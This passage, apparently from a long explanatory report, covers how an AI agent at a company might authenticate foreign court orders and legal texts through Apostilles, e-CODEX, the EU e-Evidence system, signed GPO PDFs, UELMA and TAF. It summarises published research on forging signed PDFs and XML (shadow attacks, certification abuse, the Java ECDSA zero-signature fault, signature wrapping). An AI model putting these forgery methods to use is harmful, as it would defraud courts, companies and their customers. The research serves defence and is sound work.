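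Suppose Elena Ríos, a judge in Panama, signs an order and someone obtains an Apostille for it. The Apostille would give the country, her name, her capacity as a judge and the name of the court whose seal the order bears. Six more entries identify the Apostille and the authority that issued it, according to HCCH's *Outline 1961 Apostille Convention* (2022).

Signing certificates such as Ortiz's and Tamm's rarely contain anything like the capacity entry. In the EU, they need only confirm the holder's name or pseudonym, according to the European Commission. An Apostille would show a foreign recipient that an authority in Panama recognises Ríos as having signed as a judge. This supports the sixth of the seven links between a valid signature and a binding order, which is that the signer holds the office.

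It does not support the seventh, that the office has the power to make the order. The *Explanatory Report* (2026) of the International Commission on Civil Status (CIEC) states that legalisation certifies neither that the information in a document is accurate nor that the issuing authority acted within its powers. The same is true of an Apostille, which would still be correct if Ríos had exceeded her powers. Nor does an Apostille make a foreign order enforceable. German law and any treaty between the two countries determine whether a German company has to obey a Panamanian court.

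The Convention also lets any bearer of a document request an Apostille, so an Apostille on an order does not show that the court sent the order. A party to the case could obtain an Apostille for a genuine order, wait until the court had withdrawn the order, and then present the order and its Apostille to the company. An Apostille records facts about a signature, and no authority commits to cancelling it when the order lapses. The agent would still have to ask the court whether the order was in force.

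### Checking an electronic Apostille

Under the Apostille Convention, the signature and seal on an Apostille need no further certification. This makes the system simple, but it also means that a forger only has to produce a convincing Apostille. To guard against forgery, the Convention requires each issuing authority to keep a register of its Apostilles and, on request, confirm whether the details on one match the register.

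HCCH's electronic Apostille Programme (e-APP) adds digital signatures to this design. It has two components, which states can adopt separately: e-Apostilles, which are electronic files with a digital signature, and e-Registers, which people can consult online. An AI agent at the German company could check Ríos's order like this:

1. Verify the digital signature on the e-Apostille, which belongs to the issuing authority in Panama and not to Ríos.
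2. Find Panama's e-Register through the list on HCCH's website. A link or QR code in the file could lead to a copy of the register that a forger had set up.
3. Look up the Apostille's number and date, and compare Ríos's name and capacity with the order.
4. Compare the order with the copy in the register, if the register has one.
5. Verify Ríos's own digital signature, if the file still contains it.

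The agent may get stuck at the first step because the Convention has no counterpart to the EU's signed trusted lists. Somebody has to find and install the Panamanian authority's trust anchor. The register is then the more useful check, and it also works for paper Apostilles.

How much the register reveals depends on the country. Gomes de Freitas (2026), in *The implementation and practical operation of the e-APP*, presented a survey to which 47 of the Convention's parties had replied by April 2026. Their e-Registers contained the following:

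| Item in the register | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Number and date of the Apostille | 100% |
| Signer's name and capacity, or the authority whose seal the document bears | 95% |
| Name or type of the document | 63% |
| Copy of the Apostille | 58% |
| Copy of the document | 55% |

The last row matters most for catching forgeries. Suppose a forger gets a genuine Apostille for a harmless certificate that Ríos signed and attaches it to a fake deletion order in her name. The number, date, name and capacity would all match the register. Only a copy or a good description of the original document would expose the swap, unless the e-Apostille's digital signature also covers that document. Some respondents had refused incoming e-Apostilles because they could not link them clearly to a document, for example when one arrived detached or incomplete.

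Issuing authorities also differ in which documents they accept. Of the respondents that answered a question about formats, 93% issue e-Apostilles for electronic documents, 72% for paper documents scanned by an official, and 28% for scans made by the applicant. An applicant's scan could contain a signature pasted from another document, so comparing its appearance with a signature on file would not be enough to verify it. About 30% of respondents keep only the e-Apostille's digital signature and lose the one on the underlying document. The recipient then cannot check the judge's signature directly and must rely entirely on the issuing authority.

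### How widely states use e-Apostilles

The Convention had 129 parties in January 2026, according to HCCH's *1961 Apostille Convention* (2026). Of these, 59 had adopted at least one component of the e-APP and 42 had adopted both. Bangladesh, France, Mongolia and Panama introduced both in 2025, while China, Mexico and Singapore began issuing e-Apostilles. HCCH's *e-APP Notifications* lists nine more updates in 2026, from countries including Japan, Rwanda and Ukraine. These figures don't include the number of e-Apostilles in circulation.

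Getting a foreign office to accept an e-Apostille is harder than issuing one. Only half of the respondents to Gomes de Freitas's survey could process every e-Apostille they received. Nineteen reported having their own e-Apostilles refused abroad. The reasons included files that would not open, signatures that recipients could not verify, and demands for ink signatures. The most common remedy was to issue a paper Apostille instead, which loses the digital signature. HCCH held two meetings on the problem in 2025, but delegates could not say whether it came from national laws, poor training or something else.

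Gomes de Freitas did not list forgery among the reasons for refusal. This is only weak evidence that forged e-Apostilles are rare, because a recipient who can't verify an e-Apostille can't recognise a forged one, and a successful forgery would not be refused. The survey also did not ask specifically about fraud.

### One request through e-CODEX

An Apostille travels with a document to any recipient, while e-CODEX works only between members of its network, which lets it automate more of the check. Regulation (EU) 2022/850 gave the system a legal basis and made eu-LISA, the EU agency for large IT systems in justice and home affairs, responsible for running it. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2519* (2022) set out the technical requirements eu-LISA needed to take it over.

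An e-CODEX access point consists of a connector, which links a national court system to the network, and a gateway, which exchanges messages with other gateways. Suppose a court in Lyon asks a court in Kraków to deliver a summons to a man who lives there:

1. A clerk in Lyon fills in the standard form in the French court's software and signs it digitally.
2. The French connector validates the signature with a software library called DSS. The manual, a copy of which HARICA, a Greek certificate authority, publishes, covers the same steps that the German agent would take with an Estonian order, including the certificate chain, revocation and the grade of signature.
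3. The connector writes the result into a report called the TrustOK token, with one version for software and a PDF for people.
4. It packs the documents into a container, a single file like Estonia's, and signs the container.
5. The French gateway encrypts the message and sends it to the Polish gateway.
6. The Polish connector checks the signature on the container and passes the contents to the court in Kraków. The connectors also generate signed receipts, so Lyon learns whether the request got through.

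The first page of the PDF report gives a legal assessment, with a stamp for success or failure. The second gives the technical result in green, yellow or red, with details from the signer's certificate, including any attributes of the signer, such as a title. The rest is the original report from the French validation software.

A judge in Kraków therefore doesn't need to know how French certificates work. But the judge depends on the French connector, and an intruder who controlled it could attach a green report to a forged request. If the request contains a digital signature, the Polish side can guard against this by validating the signature again. Some national systems identify the clerk by a login instead, so there is no signature to recheck. The report then names the institution that sent the document and, where available, the author. The login evidence stays in Lyon, so the Polish court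 has to rely on the sending system's report.

The report also leaves the legal questions to the judge in Kraków, who has to decide what to do about a yellow result, whether the request meets the conditions of the EU law it relies on, and whether the summons is one the Polish court can deliver. The assessment on the first page concerns the signature or login, so a successful result does not establish that the court in Lyon had the power to make the request.

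Administrators under eu-LISA's management produce the list of trusted members as a configuration package, which contains the addresses and public certificates of all the access points, and each operator installs it. The Polish connector therefore already has the French key, which avoids the problem that the German agent had with Panama. A new package takes effect seven days after its creation, which could be a long time if a thief had stolen an access point's key. The Commission's decision does not mention a quicker way to remove an access point, although operators could presumably warn each other directly.

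By 2022 there were technical formats for ten procedures, including small claims, European arrest warrants and the service of documents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2844* (2023) extends digital exchange across cross-border civil, commercial and criminal cases. In its recitals, the European Union calls for a uniform instrument for exchanging case data and favours e-CODEX because states can join without replacing their existing court systems.

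### Orders addressed directly to companies

Until recently, a French judge who wanted data from a German cloud company normally had to ask the German authorities for help. The e-Evidence Regulation, (EU) 2023/1543, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets the judge send an order directly to the company. A European Production Order requires the company to hand over data, and a European Preservation Order requires it to keep data until a later request. Heuking's *E-Evidence Act in Force* (2026) notes that the regulation applies in every member state except Denmark.

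The company receives a certificate, a standard form summarising the order. The authority that issued or validated the order must sign the form and certify that its contents are accurate and correct. An Apostille does not certify a document's contents, but it comes from a separate body, whereas here the authority vouches for its own document. The company normally has 10 days to hand over the data but only eight hours in an emergency, which leaves very little time to investigate a suspicious order.

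Authentication depends mostly on the channel a document arrives through. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1550* (2025) specifies an IT system in which national systems exchange messages through e-CODEX access points. Companies connect to it through a programming interface or a website that the member states provide. An order from Lyon to a German company would pass from the French system to the German one over e-CODEX, and the company would collect it from the German interface. The company's AI agent needs to authenticate only that interface, using its certificate, because each earlier part of the route has authenticated the one before. A forged order sent by email would not have passed through this route, even if it copied the form perfectly. American providers have no such common channel, which is partly why someone could use a forged warrant to get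 a victim's address from Verizon.

The Commission's rules require technical measures, such as certificates, signatures and seals, to prove where a message came from, but they do not specify which grade of signature the French judge must use on the form. A company might therefore receive strong evidence that the order came through the official system but weaker evidence of which judge signed it. For example, an official in Lyon who misused a colleague's account could send an order that passed every technical check.

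The Commission also runs a database of the authorities that may issue these orders. It lists their areas of competence where relevant and shows whether each national member of Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, has the power to issue them. This is close to CISA's list of authorised signers. However, the database's interface is open to competent authorities, Eurojust and the European Public Prosecutor's Office but not to companies, so a company's agent can't use it to check whether a court may issue production orders. The agent has to rely on the national systems to check, and the rules don't expressly require them to block an order from an authority that is missing from the database.

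Forgers are likely to target the exceptions to the normal channel. When the system is unavailable, authorities may use another channel if it is swift, secure and reliable and lets the recipient establish that the message is authentic. The rules do not specify how the recipient should do that. A national system could be down for about 175 hours a year, in addition to planned maintenance, and still meet the 98% availability target. A forger could email an "emergency" order, blame an outage and demand the data within eight hours.

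An agent that received such an email could check whether the claimed outage was real, because member states must promptly publish outages that affect the company interface or tell the companies about them. It could also call the issuing authority, which should be able to confirm that the sender recorded the message in its own national system, as required. The agent should find the authority's telephone number independently, since the one on the form may be the forger's.

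A company can also accidentally help protect a forger by encrypting the data it returns. A judge may send a certificate with an order so that the company can encrypt the data for the investigators. If a forger supplied the certificate, only the forger can decrypt the data.

### What a company can do about a doubtful order

Under the European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, a company can ask for clarification if a production order is incomplete, contains manifest errors or lacks necessary information. The authority must respond within five days, and the company does not have to produce the data until it does. The company may also point out that, based only on the information in the form, an order could conflict with legal immunities or press freedom.

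The European Union's regulation has no separate procedure for a company that doubts an order's authenticity. If an order looks genuine but the agent distrusts its source, the company would have to use the general provision for other reasons, which requires it to explain itself to the issuing authority before the deadline. A recital covers the case where a company thinks an order was issued in breach of the regulation's conditions, and describes the exchange as a chance to correct or reconsider the order. CISA's statute says that recipients may ignore unsigned subpoenas, but neither EU provision says that a company may ignore an order that arrives outside the official system.

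When an order asks for the most sensitive data, an authority in the company's own country can help check that the order is real. The issuing authority must send that authority a copy of any order for message content or for most traffic data (records of who communicated with whom and when). The authority then has 10 days to object, and the company normally waits for it before handing over the data. A German company's agent could ask the German authority whether it had received the copy. The agent would have to ask, because the authority may be silent either because it has no objection or because the order is forged and it never received a copy.

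This check has two gaps. The issuing authority does not have to send a copy if it reasonably believes that the offence took place in its own country and that the person lives there. In an emergency, the company must hand over the data before the 96-hour period for objections ends. The German authority could then require the French one to delete the data, but that would not help if a criminal had received it.

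The regulation also requires a company that receives a production order to act quickly to preserve the data, which does not involve disclosing it. An agent could therefore save a copy of the customer's files as soon as the order arrived and hand them over only after authenticating the order. If the order proved to be forged, the company could discard the copy with little harm to the customer.

### The first weeks

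The official channel became compulsory at about the same time as the regulation began to apply. The European Commission says that authorities and companies must use the channel from one year after the Commission adopted the implementing rules on 28 July 2025. According to the law firm Reed Smith, companies already offering services in the EU on 18 February 2026 had until 18 August to name an establishment or representative to receive orders, and they register through a Commission portal. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* adds that each company must ensure its representative can use the system.

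Many governments were not ready when the EU e-Evidence Regulation took effect. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026), written by a Dutch law firm that day, reported significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other member states. Some countries had not designated competent authorities, according to Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching*, although companies' obligations started on schedule. Eurojust had also found difficulties with notifications, deadlines and differences between national models, according to Agence Europe's *Implementing e-Evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues*.

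These gaps also make orders harder to authenticate. If a country has not designated its authorities, the Commission's database can't list them correctly, and a company that asks who may sign orders there may get no clear answer. A genuine court may be missing from the list, and a forger can choose a country whose arrangements are unclear and use the confusion to explain why the order came by email. The early accounts come mainly from lawyers advising companies on how to prepare, and they do not show how many orders authorities have sent or whether anyone has forged one.

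## Official texts of laws and regulations

A valid signature on an order doesn't show that the law allows the order. Suppose a cloud company's AI agent receives a subpoena, properly signed by a CISA official, that asks about 30 devices when the statute allows at most 20. The agent can object only if it knows the limit. If someone had changed the 20 to 50 in the agent's copy of the statute, the subpoena would look lawful. Several publishers of law now sign their texts, though often not in the formats that software reads.

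### GPO's signed PDFs

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) publishes the documents of Congress and federal agencies on the GovInfo website. GPO began signing PDFs in early 2008 with the president's budget for fiscal year 2009. GPO (2020) requires its PDFs to have the digital signature of the Superintendent of Documents, a GPO official, and a picture of an eagle as a seal of authenticity. But GPO's *What's Available* describes only "many" of the PDFs as signed, so a missing signature does not prove forgery.

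To verify a statute, a reader can follow the procedure that GPO recommends:

1. Download the PDF and open it in Adobe Acrobat or Reader. A web browser may display the file without checking the signature.
2. Look for a blue ribbon near the top of the window. If the content has changed, a yellow warning icon appears instead.
3. Click the eagle. The software reports whether the certification is valid, whether anyone has modified the document and whether the signer's identity is valid.
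4. Check that the signer is the Superintendent of Documents.

The eagle does not authenticate a PDF without the other steps. GPO tells readers who want to annotate a signed PDF to print it to a new PDF, and warns that the new file will still show the eagle but will have no signature. A forger could do the same and then change the 20 to 50. An AI agent that looked only at an image of the page would see the same eagle on the original and the forgery.

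A valid signature means GPO vouches that the document has not changed since GPO released it, but it does not mean the document is law. GPO also publishes bills, and it signs PDFs for other agencies, according to GPO's *Digital Content Solutions*. The Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act lapsed in January 2023, but a signed PDF of the bill would still verify. The signature also does not show whether the text changed before release. When Maria Ortiz signs her agency's notice, her signature covers the file she submits, and the public has to rely on the Office of the Federal Register and GPO to reproduce it correctly.

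### The formats that software reads

Developers usually prefer XML for programs that work with legal texts because it labels each part of a document, such as its agency, title and effective date. GPO offers bulk XML files for bills, statutes, regulations and the Federal Register. GPO (2009), in a guide last revised in 2015, explains that the Federal Register XML files have no digital signatures and are not part of the official edition. Tables may be distorted in ways that could affect a regulation's meaning, and graphics are missing. GPO also doesn't vouch for the files once they are on another site.

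| Version | Official? | Digitally signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Register, PDF on GovInfo | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Register, plain text on GovInfo | Yes | No |
| Federal Register, XML | No | No |
| FederalRegister.gov web pages | No | No |
| eCFR, the continuously updated online code of regulations | No | No |

Nextgov's *XML versions of online federal regulations lack signature of authenticity* (2010) reported that law librarians were worried someone could alter unsigned XML without readers noticing. GPO had said it was evaluating ways to sign XML. The government's data catalogue entry, *Federal Register in XML*, still describes the files as "not yet an official format" and refers readers who need more assurance to the signed PDFs.

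In *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, GPO also announced a public preview of a server that lets language models search and retrieve GovInfo documents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. According to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2025), Mark Caudill of GPO said that this spared the office from choosing the "best" AI agent. The server is a much better source than a model's memory of its training data, which may be years old, but GPO's announcement does not mention signatures. An agent that connects to the server can authenticate the connection, much as a company can authenticate a national interface for e-Evidence orders. But if the agent then passes the text to a second agent, the second agent has no signature to verify.

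An agent could get around this by reading the XML, verifying the signature on the PDF of the same document, and comparing the two texts. The Federal Register's website makes this easier by linking each document to its official PDF. Line breaks and tables would cause some false alarms, as scanned warrants do in WarrInt, but the comparison would still reveal a 20 that had been changed to a 50.

### The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act

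Some American states have stopped printing certain legal materials and publish them only online, as Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* describes. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2011), known as UELMA, is a model law that states can adopt to deal with this. When a state designates an electronic version as official, the *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* gives its publisher three duties:

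- to provide a way of authenticating the text;
- to preserve it, in print or electronically, with backups and in a form that people can still use;
- to keep it "reasonably available for use by the public on a permanent basis".

In return, courts presume that an authenticated text is an accurate copy. The presumption extends to texts that other adopting states have authenticated. A California court would therefore presume that an authenticated Colorado statute was accurate, and anyone who disputed the wording would have to show that it was wrong.

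Colorado was the first state to adopt the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, and California, Minnesota and North Dakota had followed by April 2013, according to the Library of Congress (2013). The District of Columbia adopted it in 2017. *Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF* (Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a paper on signing legal texts, puts the total at over 20 states. Montana's governor signed that state's version in April 2025, according to BillTrack50, and Arkansas's version took effect on 1 January 2026 (Justia, *Uniform Electronic Legal Materials Act*, 2025).

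UELMA lets each publisher choose its technology. D.C. Code's *Authentication of official electronic record* (2017) requires only "a method for a user to determine" that a text is unaltered. A signed PDF would satisfy this wording, and a web page that compares an uploaded file with the official one might too. Montana Legislature's *HB 111* (2025) lists compatibility with other states' methods as a consideration, but only "to the extent practicable". An AI agent that handled orders from every adopting state might therefore need many different procedures. D.C.'s duty also covers only the copy that a user gets from the official publisher, so it would not help an agent check a statute that arrived as an attachment to an order.

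### The EU's Official Journal

The EU publishes its laws in the Official Journal, whose electronic edition has been the authentic one since 1 July 2013. The online edition therefore has legal effect in its own right, whereas the official version of the US Code of Federal Regulations is still the printed one.

The 2013 regulation, which Lexploria reproduces, required an advanced electronic signature, so a person had to sign. According to European Sources Online, an electronic seal would let the EU automate signing and publish faster. *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/2056* (2018) then allowed either a qualified signature or a qualified seal, and the Publications Office now uses a seal.

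Anyone can check an issue of the Official Journal on *CheckLex*, a website of the EU Publications Office, by uploading the issue's PDF and XML files. The XML file appears to hold the seal, so an agent that saved only the PDF might have nothing to verify. An agent could also check the seal with its own software, using the certificates that the EU publishes on EUR-Lex, its legal website. The software can trace a qualified seal through the same trusted lists as an Estonian official's signature.

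The electronic edition of the EU's Official Journal has been the authentic one since 2013, with some exceptions. EUR-Lex's *Legally binding printed editions* lists three issues, from December 2013, July 2014 and October 2019, whose paper version has legal value because the Publications Office's computer systems failed. The online copies of those issues are for information only. Under a rule in force since March 2024, a printed edition issued during such a failure has legal effect only until the electronic one appears.

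### Washington, D.C.'s signed XML

The District of Columbia signs the structured files that software reads. It began working with Open Law Library, a non-profit, in 2017, and the District's adoption of UELMA led to a system called The Archive Framework (TAF). NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Preserving the Letter and the Context of the Law Through TAF* (2026) describes how Open Law Library built TAF in 2019 with a university security laboratory. Fourteen American jurisdictions now use TAF, including Maryland, Baltimore and several tribal governments.

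Suppose the D.C. Council changes a notice period from 30 days to 60:

1. The publisher's staff save the new XML and HTML files in Git, a program that software developers use to keep every version of their work. Git computes an identifier for the whole collection, and the identifier changes if anyone alters a file.
2. The staff put that identifier in a separate record, which can also contain legal dates such as when the change takes effect. They sign the record with keys on small USB devices. The most important changes need signatures from several keys.
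3. A reader's software downloads the law and the records. It checks the signed records one by one, in order, and then checks that the files match the identifiers.

If a hacker changed the 60 to 6 on the server, the files would no longer match the signed identifier, and the software would refuse the new text. Vaderna and colleagues, who include TAF's developers, simulated attacks like this one:

| Attack | Result |
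|---|---|
| Change the law's text but not the signed records | Detected |
| Change the text and the records without the signing keys | Detected |
| Serve an old version, using some stolen keys | Detected |
| Change the dates in a signed record | Detected |
| Delete recent versions of both the law and the records | Detected only by readers who had already downloaded them |
| Steal enough keys to sign as the publisher | Not detected |

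The deletion attack is the most worrying for an AI agent that downloads the law afresh for each order. If a hacker removed the amendment everywhere, the agent would get the 30-day version with valid signatures. An agent that had kept yesterday's copy would notice the deletion, as would a library with its own copy. Keeping a copy takes little computing time. The researchers' software checked all 3,346 signed versions of San Mateo's city law in about 21 seconds and added a new version in less than a third of a second.

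The first copy is harder to authenticate. Someone has to confirm it with the publisher by another route, since a forger could set up a complete, properly signed collection under D.C.'s name. This is the same problem as choosing a trust anchor. If libraries later hold conflicting copies, the software can't determine which is right. Git still uses SHA-1 by default, the weak hash function that GSA warns about in Word. The researchers claim protection for only about ten years.

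### Whether the text is still in force

A signature on a legal text remains valid after the legislature has changed the law. For example, the EU's 2013 regulation on its Official Journal required an advanced signature on each issue, but the Council replaced that article in 2018. An agent that read only the 2013 regulation would have a correct copy of the law as adopted, but might reject a genuine issue that had a seal instead.

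American regulations present a similar difficulty because the current text is unofficial and the official annual edition may be months out of date. Under the federal statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 44, §1510*, the published Code of Federal Regulations, together with later amendments in the daily Federal Register, is proof of the regulations' text and that they are in effect. An agent that wanted this level of proof would have to apply every later amendment to the annual edition itself. The eCFR applies the amendments and is generally current within two business days, but its *Part 5—General* carries a notice that the eCFR "is not an official legal edition".

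Even the eCFR's text can omit published rules that have not yet taken effect. eCFR's *Recent Changes* (2026) shows that on 27 February 2026 the editors inserted new text into some parts, such as 29 CFR 103, but only linked to the new rules for others, such as 40 CFR 372, because they insert a linked rule when it takes effect. An agent that ignored the links could correctly judge an order to be carried out that day but misjudge one to be carried out a month later.

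TAF handles dates better, because software can request the law as of a given date, such as 1 January 2023, and get a signed answer. But the publisher chooses the dates, and TAF doesn't check them against an independent clock. If the publisher later corrects the text, there can be more than one signed answer for the same day. While preparing to use TAF, several publishers found missing paragraphs and numbering errors dating back to the 1970s. An official who followed the published text before such a correction may have acted on wording the legislature never passed, and a signature on that text would have been valid.

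A verified PDF would let the agent and CISA agree on the statute's wording, but they could still disagree about whether the subpoena is legal. Suppose its 30 devices are a factory controller and 29 sensors. The statute's limit applies to "devices or systems", so the agent would have to decide whether the factory has 30 devices or one system.

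## Signed PDFs and faults in verification software

GPO asks readers to open a PDF in Adobe Acrobat or Reader and look at the result of the signature check. An AI agent would need a similar program, and such programs have often been wrong. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany altered signed PDFs without a signing key and opened them in 22 viewers. They got 21 of the viewers to show the altered text with a message that the signature was valid.

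### What a PDF signature covers

A PDF file contains objects, such as pages, fonts and pictures, and a table that gives the position of each one. A program can edit a PDF without rewriting it by appending new objects and a new table to the end of the file. The viewer then uses the newest version of each object. The PDF standard calls this an incremental update.

A signing program adds a signature in the same way. The signature can't cover itself, so the file lists which bytes the signer hashed, in four numbers called the byte range. Suppose a signed order is 10,000 bytes long and the signature value fills the 2,000 bytes that start at position 6,000. The byte range is [0 6000 8000 2000], which means the first 6,000 bytes of the file and the 2,000 bytes that start at position 8,000. The verifier hashes those two stretches and skips the signature value between them.

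If somebody appends 500 bytes to a signed 10,000-byte PDF, the signed bytes stay the same and the signature still verifies. The appended bytes may contain a new version of the page, so the viewer could display a page that says DELETE while reporting a valid signature on the original, which says KEEP.

The PDF standard allows additions to a signed file so that, for example, a second judge can sign an order without invalidating the first judge's signature. People also fill in forms and attach comments after someone has signed. A viewer therefore has to decide whether each addition is harmless.

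### The 2019 study of viewers and online services

In *1 Trillion Dollar Refund* (2019), Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues counted a PDF viewer as vulnerable if it displayed altered content with the same signature messages it showed for the original file. The title refers to a demonstration in which, according to Ruhr University Bochum, they turned the amount due on a signed invoice into a refund of a trillion dollars.

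The researchers found three kinds of fault. Four viewers skipped the signature check when data it needed were missing, yet still displayed a success message. Adobe's Acrobat Reader DC and Reader XI had only this fault. Eleven failed to notice some appended content, often because it was malformed and the code that looks for changes did not recognise it, while the code that draws the page repaired it. Seventeen accepted a gap in the signed data larger than the signature value needed, which left room for unsigned content in the middle of the file. Only an abandoned Linux version of Adobe Reader from 2013 resisted every attack.

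Mladenov and colleagues blame the faults on the PDF standard, which did not explain how to verify a signature, and on the viewers' tolerance of errors. That tolerance is useful for opening damaged files, but it helps forgers when the program is verifying a signature.

The researchers also examined eight online validation services, which accept an uploaded file and return a report. Six of the seven they could test were vulnerable. They could not test the eighth, an Estonian service, because it rejected valid files too. The vulnerable services included DocuSign, the service of Austria's telecoms regulator and a copy of DSS version 5.2 run by Italy's digital agency. DSS is the software that e-CODEX connectors use to validate signatures. Version 5.2 reported that the signature covered the full PDF when it covered only part, while the European Commission's version 5.3.1 resisted all the attacks.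 The tests took place in 2018, so they are weak evidence about the versions that courts use now.

An agent that calls such a service is in a worse position than a person with a viewer, because the service returns a result without the text it checked. If the agent then reads the file with another program, the result may not apply to the text the agent reads.

Mladenov and colleagues proposed a strict rule that the signed range must run from the first byte of the file to the last, with a gap containing only the signature value. Under this rule, the first judge's signature becomes invalid once a second judge signs, because it no longer reaches the end of the file. Most vendors fixed the faults promptly, but according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Shadow Attacks* (2020), the countermeasures for appended content relied on sorting additions into dangerous and harmless ones. This left an opening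 for attacks that used additions classed as harmless.

### Shadow attacks

In the 2019 study, the forger started with a file that somebody else had written and signed. *Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) considers a forger who helps prepare the document before it is signed. Suppose a litigant drafts a PDF that shows a picture of an order to preserve a customer's files, with an order to delete them hidden underneath. The judge sees the preservation order and signs the PDF. The litigant then appends an update that stops PDF viewers from displaying the picture, and the deletion order appears above the judge's valid signature.

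Other versions of the attack replace a font, so that the same characters look different on the page, or switch the viewer to a second document hidden in the file. All use features the PDF standard allows. The forger is limited to what the file contained at signing, so a judge's signature on one prepared order can't authenticate an unlimited number of others.

Courts that adopt digital signatures should take this risk seriously, because parties often draft the orders they want. If the judge signed a party's own PDF, hidden layers would be more likely to survive than if chambers made a new PDF from an editable copy of the draft, which the Los Angeles court already requires.

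The researchers tested 29 PDF viewers and found 16 vulnerable, including Adobe's and Foxit's. Another ten had a limited vulnerability because they showed the same warning for a legitimate second signature as for changed text. A user who often sees that warning on genuine contracts will probably learn to ignore it. By 7 December 2020, about seven months after the researchers reported the flaws, vendors had fixed 15 of the 26 affected programs.

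Mainka and colleagues conclude that a viewer must break the standard to be secure, but their follow-up suggests the conflict is less stark. Adobe told them that its software now compares the document with and without the later additions, and they confirmed that the fix worked. Such a comparison can accept a second signature and still detect a changed page.

They also built a tool that looks for hidden content before anyone signs. At that stage it can't usefully detect the version of the attack that uses fonts, since PDFs normally contain several fonts. They tested the tool only on 26 files of their own, so its false alarm rate on ordinary court documents is unknown.

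### Certified documents

A certified PDF has a special first signature with which the issuer can state what others may change. There are three levels:

- nobody may change anything;
- others may fill in forms and add signatures;
- others may also add annotations, such as comments and highlighting.

*Breaking the Specification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPO publishes certified PDFs and that the two looser levels of certification permit much more than an issuer would expect. An annotation can be a text box that looks like part of the page, and whoever adds a new signature can choose its appearance and position. If a ministry certified an order about 20 devices and allowed annotations, a forger could cover the "20" with a text box containing "50".

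Of 26 PDF viewers, 15 displayed a certification as valid despite a misleading annotation, and eight did so despite a misleading signature. *Two new attacks break PDF certification* (2021), a summary from CASA, a university security research centre, lists 24 as affected, including those that displayed only a general notice. The other two, both macOS programs, rejected every added annotation, contrary to the standard.

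A careful reader could often have found the forged annotation in a side panel that lists comments, but none of the viewers opened that panel automatically. In 15 viewers, programming errors let the researchers keep the annotation out of the panel. Choosing the strictest level would not always have helped, because 11 viewers enforced the levels incorrectly. Rohlmann and colleagues, though specialists, sometimes had trouble telling from the warnings whether a file had passed verification.

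Certification could also let a document run privileged code on the reader's computer. Adobe's programs allowed this if the user fully trusted the document's certificate, and the researchers could add such code after certification. The code could, for example, open a website without asking the user. Adobe fixed this in November 2020. An operator who sets an agent's software to trust a ministry's certificate should therefore check what else that setting permits.

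| Study | Tested | Vulnerable | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mladenov and colleagues | 22 viewers | 21 | Most vendors responded promptly |
| Mladenov and colleagues | 8 online services, one of which gave no usable result | 6 | As above |
| Mainka and colleagues | 29 viewers | 16, and 10 more in a limited way | 15 programs fixed and 11 unfixed by December 2020 |
| Rohlmann and colleagues | 26 viewers | 15 to annotations, 8 to signatures | Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice by early 2021 |

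All three studies are laboratory tests and do not show that criminals have used these methods.

### The Java error that accepted zeros

The Bochum researchers bypassed the cryptographic check. In April 2022 Oracle fixed a fault in the check itself, in the Java programming platform's implementation of ECDSA, the standard signature algorithm for elliptic-curve keys.

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The verifier divides both the document's hash and r by s, uses the results to combine the curve's base point with the signer's public key, and checks that the first coordinate of the resulting point equals r. If r and s are both zero, the division is undefined, and the standard requires the verifier to reject the signature before starting the calculation. Java's code omitted this check. Its calculation produced zero, which matched r, so it accepted the signature for any document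 and any signer.

Feisty Duck's *Two Zeros Bypass Java's ECDSA Signature Check* traces the fault to Java 15, whose developers had rewritten older C++ code in Java. The security researcher Neil Madden found it in November 2021. He pointed out that Wycheproof, a set of cryptographic tests that Google had already published, would have caught it.

Companies that used the code also had trouble judging their exposure. Connect2id, which maintains a Java library for signed login data, first announced that its library blocked the attack. It corrected this and apologised in *CVE-2022-21449* (2022), named after the fault's catalogue number, because the library did not block every form of the attack.

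This fault would have been far easier to exploit than the ROCA flaw in Estonia's cards, because a forger would have needed only a copy of an official's certificate and a signature made of two zeros to fool a verifier running the faulty Java code. Estonia could suspend the weak cards, but no government could have protected a company from the Java fault by revoking certificates, because the officials' keys were sound. Each relying party had to update its own software.

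### Checking one part of a file and using another

XML files have a related weakness because a signature may cover only one labelled part, which the software must find, verify and then use. In a signature wrapping attack, the forger leaves the signed part somewhere in the file and adds an unsigned one, so the software verifies the first and acts on the second. Mladenov and colleagues trace the idea to a 2005 paper on XML messages, and software still had serious faults of this kind twenty years later.

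In March 2025 such a fault came to light in ruby-saml, a library that websites use for single sign-on. Under the SAML standard, an organisation's login server sends a website a signed XML statement of who the user is. GitHub Security Lab found that ruby-saml read each statement with two different programs, and the same query could return a different part of the file from each. According to GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, an attacker who had one valid signature made with the organisation's key could write new statements and log in as any of its users. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the fault 9.3 out of 10 in its notice *CVE-2025-25292* and lists the repaired versions, 1.12.4 and 1.18.0.

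A fault like this could affect e-CODEX requests from courts that identify the clerk by login instead of by signature. If the sending system used a faulty login library, an outsider with one signed statement might be able to file a request as the clerk, and the connector's report would still be green.

The EU's trusted lists are signed XML files too. If an agent's software verified one part of a list and read the approved certificate authorities (CAs) from another, a forger could add a CA of their own. Every later check would then succeed, even on an invented official's certificate. This case is hypothetical, but the code that reads the list needs as much care as the code that verifies the order.

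### Text that a program reads and text that a person sees

A person usually looks at a PDF page, but an AI agent often receives text that another program has extracted from the file. The page and the text can differ, and the bytes the judge signed may contain both versions.

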